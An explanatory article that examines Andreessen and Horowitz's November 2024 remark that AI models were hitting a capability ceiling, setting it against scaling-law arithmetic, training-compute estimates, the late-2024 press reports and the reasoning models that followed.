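# Andreessen and Horowitz's November 2024 remark that AI models were hitting a ceiling

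## What Andreessen and Horowitz said in November 2024

In a podcast episode released on 5 November 2024, the American venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said that the leading AI models were reaching the same ceiling, and that adding chips no longer brought matching gains in intelligence. Andreessen co-created Netscape Navigator, the first mainstream web browser. He and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, in 2009. The firm has backed Facebook, Airbnb and Lyft, and by 2024 it was one of the most aggressive investors in AI startups.

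Within about ten days The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that large AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. A wide dispute followed over whether AI had hit a "scaling wall", the supposed point where more training of the usual kind stops producing worthwhile gains.

### Training compute and scaling laws

The remark was about large language models, which are neural networks trained on text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Companies train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each fragment from what came before. Pretraining runs mostly on GPUs, the kind of chip that also runs most finished models.

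Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they are and how long they run. A company that doubles its GPUs but halves the length of the run uses the same amount of compute, so the number of GPUs is only a rough guide to training compute.

Researchers can judge the result by measuring prediction error, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. They can also score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. Prediction error tends to fall smoothly as training grows. A benchmark score has a maximum, so a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has almost no room left to improve on that test.

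A scaling law is a measured regularity by which prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that such gains were mathematically predictable for images, speech and text alike, according to Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, an article for TIME. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020. In the OpenAI paper of that year, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues found that error is proportional to training compute raised to the power of about −0.05, provided that developers choose the size of the model well for the compute they have:

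error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If compute rises tenfold, error is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundredfold rise multiplies error by about 0.79, a cut of 21%.

| Training compute | Error, as a share of the starting level | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | none |
| 10× | 89% | 11% |
| 100× | 79% | 21% |
| 1,000× | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by 11%, so adding a fixed amount of compute helps less as the total grows. If a company adds 10,000 GPUs to a cluster of 10,000, with chip speed and training time unchanged, its compute doubles and error falls by about 3.4%. Adding 10,000 GPUs to a cluster of 100,000 cuts error by about 0.5%.

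So a company can get less and less from each extra chip while the scaling law holds exactly. Those returns were poor from the start, and AI companies coped by multiplying their spending. Evidence of a change by 2024 would have to show that the same multiplication of compute brought a smaller gain than it used to. Even then, the law covers only prediction error. It doesn't predict how much an 11% cut in error would improve legal advice or code, which are much closer to what the podcast remark called "intelligence".

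More compute also requires more text. A 2022 paper from the AI company DeepMind, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that each fourfold increase in compute requires doubling the size of both the model and the dataset. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the experiments covered models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and did not establish whether the ratio held at larger scales. If it does hold, using a hundred times the compute efficiently requires ten times the text.

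### The conversation of April 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz had discussed a possible limit seven months earlier. They recorded a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024) in April, and the firm posted it in June. In it, they took listeners' questions about which startups could survive as the big models improved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had advised founders to assume those models would become a hundred times better, and Andreessen asked Horowitz whether they would.

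Horowitz "kind of" thought AI models were hitting a ceiling, then was not sure. In the transcript of a16z's recording, he said the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta had become so close that only people who studied them could tell them apart. He would have expected some of them to pull away from the others if a hundredfold improvement were under way. He did expect gains on that scale in factual accuracy and in reducing hallucination (a model's habit of stating false things confidently).

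Horowitz then asked whether human ability was the asymptote, the level that models would approach but not exceed. The argument was that people have structured the world through their language and ideas, and a model learns that structure from what they write. It becomes good at predicting how humans describe the world, which may differ from how the world is. Such a model might match the smartest people and still never find a new law of physics. Horowitz granted that perhaps one person in three billion can do that, so a model with this limit would still be extremely useful.

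Andreessen described a graph then circulating, though he didn't remember exactly what its axes were. It showed the scores of successive models levelling off at or slightly above the human level, which is roughly what one would expect of systems that learn entirely from human data. But he also asked whether the tests were too simple. If many students score 800 on both halves of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the exam cannot rank them, and one would need a test "that can actually test for Einstein". This is a serious objection to inferring a ceiling from benchmark scores, because scores on a test that is too easy level off whether or not the models are still improving.

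They also discussed the worry that a model trained on the whole internet learns to be average because most of what people post is average. Andreessen thought this was true only of the model's default answers. He said the data also includes the work of very able people, and a user can steer the model towards it. For example, asking for secure code produces code with fewer security holes than a plain request does. Horowitz agreed but still saw a potential limit at the level of the best humans.

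Andreessen then made what he called the "extreme bull case" for a hundredfold improvement, but warned that every point in it was controversial. He said that a network trained only on chess games had formed an internal model of the board and could play original moves. He also said that Meta and others had found that a model kept improving when they trained it longer on the same data, and that one person in the field had told him more computation might be enough without new text. He added that the chip shortage would pass and that engineers were tuning systems that scientists had built.

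The most consequential item in the list was a self-improvement loop, in which developers get a model to solve problems step by step, retrain it on the answers, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. Andreessen said many experts thought this was starting to work. He also suggested that a model might be better at checking code than at writing it, in which case developers could use its skill at checking to improve its writing. The loop resembles the way companies later built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

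In April, then, Horowitz was the doubter and Andreessen argued for growth. By November Andreessen was talking about a ceiling as well.

### The November claims, one by one

Observer, an American news site, reported the remark on 6 November and dated the podcast to the day before. In a Fortune article, *‘We’re running out of human knowledge’ to train AI*, Berger (2024) identified the podcast as the two men's own, The Ben & Marc Show. The episode their firm posted on 5 November is Horowitz and Andreessen's *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (2024). Its description is about policy and does not mention a ceiling, so only the date and the name of the show link the episode to the remark.

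Andreessen began by saying that two years earlier OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been "way ahead of everybody else's" model, and that now "there's six that are on par with that", as Observer quoted him. He probably meant that OpenAI no longer led the field alone, because matching GPT-3.5 was unremarkable by late 2024. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had surpassed it with GPT-4 in March 2023.

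Andreessen's next sentence made the remark famous: "They're sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities." He hedged it with "sort of", described what was happening as "at least a local topping out", and said that able people in the industry were working to break through. "Local" is a term from mathematics, where a local maximum is higher than the points around it but not necessarily the highest of all. Andreessen was describing where the models stood that autumn, and left open how long they would stay there.

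The similarity of six models does not establish that they share a ceiling, because rivals can converge either when they all run into the same obstacle or when the leader's methods spread and the others catch up. In April, Horowitz had described one way to catch up, called distillation, in which a startup uses the biggest and smartest model to make a smaller one that is nearly as good at much lower cost. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the best model is still improving, and how fast.

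Horowitz compared the improvement from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and concluded that "we've really slowed down in terms of the amount of improvement". The claim is about OpenAI's past models, the latest of which, GPT-4, was then twenty months old. Horowitz also compared two steps with one and gave no measure of improvement, though anyone with benchmark scores and estimates of training compute can quantify the comparison.

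The last claim concerned GPUs, and accounts differ over who made it. Gary Marcus attributed it to Andreessen in *CONFIRMED*, a newsletter post that took the remark as support for his long-standing warnings about scaling. Marcus quoted him as saying that GPUs were increasing at the same rate and "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". Another press account attributed slightly different words to Horowitz. Booth attributed the point to both of the firm's co-founders and quoted the phrase as "intelligence improvements", which makes better sense. Horowitz is the more likely speaker because the line follows naturally from the comparison of GPT models.

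This is the boldest of the claims, because it uses "at all" where Andreessen had used "sort of" and "at least". Its meaning also depends on "at the same rate". If the speaker meant that companies were adding the same number of GPUs each year, the scaling law predicts shrinking gains, and nothing had gone wrong. If he meant that they were multiplying their GPUs by the same factor as before, the law predicts the same proportional cut in error each time, and seeing no benefit would be surprising. The comparison with earlier GPT models suggests that he meant multiplication.

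### Their explanations

Both men pointed to a shortage of human text. In the passage Berger quoted, Andreessen said that developers train the big models by scraping the internet for nearly everything people have written, and increasingly for video and audio, and that "there's just literally only so much of that". Horowitz said, "We're running out of human knowledge."

Andreessen said that AI companies were so short of data that they were hiring thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write out answers by hand for models to learn from. He found this ironic because many people feared that AI would cause unemployment, but its immediate effect was "an AI hiring boom".

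Outside research supported the worry about data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI development, projected that companies would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained their models on more data than is usual for the amount of compute. Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders* (2024) cited figures from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data. Between April 2023 and April 2024, websites blocked AI training on 5% of all data and 25% of the data from the highest-quality sources.

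However, the dates do not fit Horowitz's argument well. His evidence of a slowdown was GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, at least three years before the middle of Epoch AI's range. A general shortage of text could explain disappointing models in the later 2020s, but it does not easily explain a slowdown that had supposedly already happened. A shortage of particular kinds of text, such as expert reasoning, might explain it, and would at least be consistent with the hiring of doctors and lawyers. The general worry is still reasonable, because under the Chinchilla ratio each further hundredfold increase in compute requires a tenfold increase in text, and the supply of text grows far more slowly than that.

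Horowitz also expected physical shortages. Chips were hard to get, and Benzinga quoted him as saying, "Once they get chips we're not going to have enough power", and after power, not enough cooling. These predictions are about how many GPUs companies will be able to run, not whether a given increase in GPUs yields less intelligence than it once did. A company can fix a shortage of electricity by building a power station, but if extra chips bring no improvement, it needs a new training method.

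### A policy discussion between investors

Andreessen and Horowitz mentioned the ceiling in passing, during a conversation about regulation. They were following up a joint statement on the policies that AI startups need, which a16z had just published with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. According to the notes they published with the episode, they also talked about the geopolitical effects of American technology policy, quarrels over censorship among people who work on AI safety, and the freedom of "Little Tech", their name for startups. The notes list one book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more capable than people could escape human control.

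The statement with Microsoft marked a change of tone. In a clip at the start of a16z's April recording, a speaker accuses Google and Microsoft of wanting the government to stop AI "from being open" while they bought every GPU they could find. But the firm's position on regulation had been consistent. It had campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

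A levelling-off would have helped that campaign, because rules such as SB 1047 were aimed at models more powerful than any yet built, and the case for them weakens if such models are not coming soon. But the firm's financial interests favoured continued progress. Earlier in 2024 it had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure, Observer noted, and it had led investments in Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, and Air Space Intelligence, which uses AI in aviation. It also ran a programme that lent GPUs to startups. Investors in that position have no obvious gain from telling the public that adding GPUs no longer improves models, which is a reason to take the remark as sincere, though loosely worded.

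A ceiling would affect their portfolio companies differently, though. Andreessen has compared selling AI models to selling rice, a product that buyers choose largely on price. If six companies offer much the same model, the price of using one should fall, which benefits startups that build applications on other companies' models. A challenger such as Mistral can also compete more easily when the leader has stopped pulling away. OpenAI had the most to lose from a shared ceiling, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been telling founders to plan for a hundredfold improvement. In April Horowitz had called Altman "a competitive genius" who would very likely make that forecast whether or not it was true.

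## The evidence and the dispute in late 2024

### Training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Horowitz's evidence of a slowdown was that OpenAI's models had improved more from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. How to interpret this depends on how much more compute OpenAI used at each step. The company published the compute figure for GPT-3 but kept GPT-4's secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders have to estimate it from limited public information. The GPT-2 figure below comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and the others come from its public table *Compute-intensive models*.

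| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Increase over the model before | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 × 10^21 | | approximate |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 160× | "Confident" |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8.2× | "Speculative" |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.1× | "Speculative" |

Compute grew by almost the same factor from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so Horowitz could have fairly compared those two steps. But he started from GPT-2, and compute rose about 1,300-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. Under the 2020 scaling law, an increase of that size cuts prediction error by about 30%, while an eightfold increase, like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, cuts it by about 10%. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 should therefore have been smaller even if nothing had slowed down.

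These estimates are rough. Epoch AI calls a figure "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of three, and "Speculative" if it could be off by a factor of thirty in either direction. An error in the GPT-3.5 figure would move the last two ratios in opposite directions. If the true figure were half the estimate, the ratios would be about 4 and 16, so their close match may be a coincidence. The difference between the two stretches Horowitz named is much more certain. For them to be equal, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-3.5 with about a third less compute than its predecessor, GPT-3, which is hard to believe.

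Nearly four years passed between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, but less than four months passed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Improvement per year had sped up, although release dates exaggerate this because OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

### How much better GPT-4 was

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests. The last column below shows the share of the gap between GPT-3.5's score and a perfect score that GPT-4 closed.

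| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 55% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks in Python) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 36% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 | 45% |

These gains were large for an eightfold increase in compute, but uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination or on two advanced high-school English exams. Both models ranked below the 5th percentile of human contestants in competitive programming.

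The MMLU comparison can be extended back to GPT-3, which the test's creators measured at 43.9% in 2020. The score rose by 26 points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and by 16 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which supports Horowitz's view if progress is measured in points. It doesn't if progress is measured by the share of remaining errors removed, which was 47% in the first step and 55% in the second.

The bar exam became the most famous of these results, because OpenAI put GPT-3.5 near the 10th percentile of candidates and GPT-4 near the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th-percentile figure roughly holds for the February exam in Illinois, which is taken mostly by people who failed in July. GPT-4 would rank at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it would rank slightly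 below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI graded the essays, which make up half the exam. Martínez still calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap.

A better test of whether GPT-4 fell short is to compare it with a forecast. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI fitted a curve to much smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

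L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final prediction error and C is the compute. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The curve predicted GPT-4's error on OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. The researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve most of the HumanEval problems, and were nearly right except on the easiest group, where it did worse than expected. So in March 2023, scaling was working about as OpenAI had predicted.

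### The twenty months before the podcast

A comparison that ends with GPT-4 does not cover the twenty months from March 2023 to November 2024. The relevant claim for that period is that companies were adding GPUs "at the same rate" without a matching gain in intelligence.

The public had little evidence on this, because no company had released a model much larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. If growth had continued at that pace after GPT-4, the largest model of November 2024 would have used ten to fifteen times GPT-4's compute. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest pre-podcast model in Epoch AI's table, used about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute by a speculative estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. Companies were buying more chips, but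 they had not yet released a model that showed what ten times the compute would do. Andreessen and Horowitz may have heard about unreleased models, but they mention none in the quoted remarks.

### Catching up with a leader

Similar amounts of training computation could explain why the six models that Andreessen mentioned had drawn level. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The same method gives 1.8 × 10^25 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Both are within a factor of about two of the estimate for GPT-4, so one would expect broadly similar models whether or not a ceiling existed.

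This explanation cannot simply be extended to every rival. In *Compute-intensive models*, the figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o are estimates from benchmark scores, so using them to explain why the scores are similar would be circular.

Some tests were also too easy to separate the leading models. By March 2023 GPT-4 had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 96.3% on a set of school science questions. A rival that made half as many mistakes on the science questions would score less than two points higher. On HumanEval, where GPT-4 still failed a third of the problems, halving the failures would add more than sixteen points.

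The releases of 2024 did not show that the best models had stopped improving. Booth's article in TIME recounted that Anthropic had updated its mid-sized model, Sonnet, until it was more capable than Opus, the company's largest. An experimental version of Google's Gemini had just taken first place from GPT-4o on a popular leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview, which spends extra time on a problem before answering, beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks and lost on others. However, none of these gains clearly came from a bigger model. Anthropic had not updated Opus and Google had not updated Ultra, as one would expect if companies found it more worthwhile to improve smaller models.

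### The reports of November 2024

The first press report appeared on 9 November, four days after the podcast. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had failed to meet expectations in internal tests and raised doubts inside the company about further progress. Amir Efrati, an editor there, wrote on X that Orion "shows how GPT improvements are slowing down".

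Gary Marcus quoted that line and Andreessen's remark together as proof that he had been right. He had published an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and he now called the remark venture capitalists' language for the same thing. The two match only loosely, because Marcus had mainly argued that scale alone would not cure hallucination or give models a grasp of abstraction, and the remark was about neither. OpenAI also released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after the article appeared. Marcus conceded to TIME that he had not known when the wall would come and that "we did get some more progress". His forecast was hard to prove wrong because it had no date, but it did name specific weaknesses, and hallucination was still a problem in 2024. Marcus also had a personal stake in the answer, through his reputation and several books.

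On 11 November Reuters published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. He said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field needed to find the right thing to scale. His view carried more weight than the investors' remark because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling and had overseen research on the GPT models. But in June he had launched Safe Superintelligence, a startup with less money and fewer chips than its rivals, and TIME pointed out that a breakdown in scaling would help it compete with them.

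Bloomberg followed on 13 November with the most detailed account, which TechCentral republished in full. Its reporters described trouble at three companies, relying mostly on people who spoke anonymously:

- OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September. The model did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because OpenAI lacked enough code to train it on. Two people said it was not as big a step up as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5.
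- Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, according to three people.
- Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as its size and cost should have brought, according to one person.

The reports supported Andreessen and Horowitz's main point, since all three companies seemed to be getting less than they had hoped from larger models. But the reports undercut Horowitz's example. He had offered the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as evidence of a slowdown, while OpenAI's insiders treated it as the standard that Orion had failed to reach. If the insiders were right, any slowdown began after GPT-4.

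None of the companies released scores for the unfinished models or said how much compute they had used, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had fallen below a trend or only below people's hopes. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, suspected that the disappointment was partly due to people's hopes. He told TIME that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

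### The companies' replies

In a podcast released on 11 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" but "empirical regularities". He said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain they would, and he named a shortage of data as one thing that could derail progress. He also said that people had predicted the end of scaling at every stage, and that he had seen them proved wrong often enough to expect it to continue. He acknowledged his own stake in the outcome, saying that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

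A spokesperson for Anthropic went further and told TIME that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". That statement and Bloomberg's account of Claude 3.5 Opus can both be true, because a model can reach the prediction error its developers forecast and still score lower than they hoped on practical tests.

When Marcus claimed on X that his forecast of diminishing returns had come true, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". He gave no evidence and did not say what he meant by a wall. Altman ran OpenAI, whose value depended on continued progress. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg or TIME.

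Satya Nadella of Microsoft addressed the debate at the company's Ignite conference on 19 November. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and said that neither is a law of physics. He welcomed the scepticism because it would encourage invention, and said that the computation a model uses while answering was a new thing to scale. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and also sold computing power to AI companies, so it stood to gain from either kind of scaling.

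Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered the question on an earnings call a day later. He said that pretraining was still scaling but was no longer enough on its own, and that developers were also scaling the training that follows it and how long models run before answering. All three require chips, and Nvidia sold most of the chips used for AI, so his reply offers little independent evidence about pretraining.

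Sutskever returned to the subject on 13 December in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in Vancouver. He said that pretraining as the field knew it would end. Computers kept getting faster and clusters larger, but there was only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel that could run out. In November he had said that results had plateaued, and he now explained why. Horowitz had given the same reason when he said that AI companies were running out of human knowledge.

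### Whether anyone had run the decisive test

Sevilla argued that it was too early to judge. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3 and, by his rough count, used 100 times the compute (Epoch AI's estimates give about 67 times). He told TIME that a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 might need up to a million GPUs. The largest cluster of its kind, which Elon Musk had built in Memphis, had 100,000.

The arithmetic supports him. A hundred times GPT-4's compute is about 2.1 × 10^27 operations. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. One chip would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in a hundred days, so the run would need roughly 600,000 chips. The Memphis cluster could provide about sixteen times GPT-4's compute in the same period.

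So nobody could yet have repeated the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a sixteenfold increase in compute is twice the estimated increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the step to which Bloomberg's sources compared Orion. If OpenAI had trained Orion with at least eight times GPT-4's compute, a disappointing result would have been evidence of weaker returns, even without a million GPUs. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used. Sevilla's argument therefore shows that a permanent wall was unproven in 2024, but it does not explain away the disappointment over Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5.

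### Four meanings of "wall"

Much of the dispute came from people using "wall" to mean different things. In the strictest sense, it means that prediction error stops following the scaling law. Marcus claimed this had happened, telling TIME that companies had made predictions from supposed mathematical laws and "the systems are not meeting them". Anthropic and Huang denied it, and Nadella and Amodei allowed that it could happen one day. Nobody published measurements showing that it had happened. The best public evidence against it was OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4, which was twenty months old by then.

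A ceiling could also mean that **error keeps falling but useful ability stops improving**. This is the natural reading of Andreessen's "ceiling on capabilities", Horowitz's slowdown and the complaint about GPUs. Sutskever also meant this in November, as did Bloomberg's sources, who judged Orion by its coding and Opus by its evaluations. Altman was probably denying this claim, because his customers pay for ability. The press reports support a weak version of it, in which gains shrink but do not disappear. Even the source on Claude 3.5 Opus said that it was better than the previous Opus.

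Sutskever in December, and both investors when they explained the ceiling, said that **the data was running out**. A data shortage can cause either of the other problems, because a model trained repeatedly on the same text learns less from each further operation. People disagreed about how soon the shortage would matter. In the same study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that text, images, video and audio together could support training runs at least 3,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of the decade. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told TIME that the shortage was already acute in reasoning and mathematics, where good data is rare. A shortage in those areas fits Orion's trouble with code better than a general shortage of text does.

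Finally, **the next step may cost more than it is worth**. Sevilla's remark about a million GPUs and Horowitz's warnings about power and cooling both concern cost, and Bloomberg reported that modest improvements might not justify the expense of the newest models. Amodei expected the price of training a leading model to rise from $100 million to $100 billion within a few years. If compute rose only in proportion to spending, that thousandfold increase would cut prediction error by about 29%. Epoch AI judged that companies could physically train a model 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 by 2030 if they invested hundreds of billions of dollars. It considered electricity the most likely constraint.

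## Reasoning models from September 2024 through 2025

The dispute of November 2024 was mostly about pretraining. On 12 September, almost eight weeks before the podcast, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model whose improvement came from another method. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced stronger reasoning models within three months after the podcast.

### How developers build a reasoning model

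Developers start with a pretrained model, which can write plausible solutions to many problems but often gets them wrong. They collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program marks the attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the attempts that succeeded and less likely to write the ones that failed. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model, much like the loop Andreessen had described in April. Nobody needs to write out the reasoning, because the program checks only the final answer.

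OpenAI kept its recipe secret, but DeepSeek published one. In the method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A formula turns these rewards into an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each attempt:

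advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Once trained, a reasoning model can use extra test-time compute, the computation it spends while answering, in two ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can check a step or abandon an approach that isn't working. It can also make many separate attempts, from which the system picks one answer, such as the most common. DeepSeek's model wrote longer answers as training went on, although it was not rewarded for length. The finished DeepSeek-R1 writes more on hard problems than on easy ones, though it still sometimes reasons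 for longer than necessary on simple questions.

### o1 and the AIME exam

OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a 15-question exam for America's strongest high school mathematics students. The table shows the scores that OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports for the 2024 exams.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 45% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
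| o1, most common answer of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The appendix to the announcement lists GPT-4o at 9% instead of 12%, which hardly affects the comparison. OpenAI had not yet released the full o1 when the podcast came out, so the fairest figure to cite against the remark is o1-preview's 45%, about four times GPT-4o's score.

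OpenAI also published two curves of o1's accuracy on the AIME. In one, accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose as the model used more compute for each answer. Both curves plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain required multiplying the compute. The scaling law for pretraining has the same drawback. OpenAI did not say how much compute either curve covered, so outsiders could not work out whether gaining a point this way took more or less compute than gaining one by pretraining.

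Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the good ones. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Submitting attempts at random would have scored 156 points on average, while selecting them with tests and a scoring function raised the score to 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

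### o3 and the cost of its best score

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, just over six weeks after the podcast. The nonprofit ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best score by a GPT model had risen from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. On 100 private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

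The high-compute run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller run and had roughly half as many failures. ARC Prize did not at first give the larger run's cost, as Willison (2024) noted on his blog. It later estimated, from the price of a related model, that the smaller run had cost $26 a puzzle and the larger one $4,560, or $456,000 in all. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Judging by the token counts, each attempt was roughly 56,000 tokens long in both runs, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones.

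OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at its low compute setting and 53% at medium. These scores were far below the December result but still at least eight times GPT-4o's. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the benchmark, the released model scored less than 3%.

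The pattern was similar on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned. In December, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, while earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version in April and got about 10%.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Outsiders could not tell how much of o1's or o3's improvement came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI might also have started from a better pretrained model. DeepSeek removed that doubt in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model they had already pretrained, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. In 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common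 of several answers to each problem.

This is the clearest evidence that ability could rise without a larger pretraining run, because the pretrained model stayed the same throughout. That model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply that pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

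The model's reasoning still relied heavily on pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to pretrain the model contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. Some of the rise may also come from better formatting, since a raw pretrained model often fails to present its answer as the test requires.

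### Two readings of the ceiling

These results ended Andreessen's "local topping out" within weeks, at least in mathematics and on puzzles, though arguably o1-preview had ended it before he spoke. The gains also depended on GPUs, which generated millions of attempts for training and long answers afterwards. If the complaint about GPUs meant that no use of extra computation was making models more intelligent, it was already wrong on 5 November.

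But the gains came from a new method, and the remark holds up better as a narrow claim about pretraining. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote of o3, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Results on his benchmark, ARC-AGI, support him, since GPT-4 used roughly 67 times GPT-3's training compute and still scored close to zero. ARC-AGI is an extreme case, though, because the same increase in compute nearly doubled the score on MMLU. Andreessen had also said that able people were working to break through the ceiling, and a new training method would count as doing so.

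The narrow reading is easier to defend, but it makes the remark much less important unless the new method soon hits a ceiling too.

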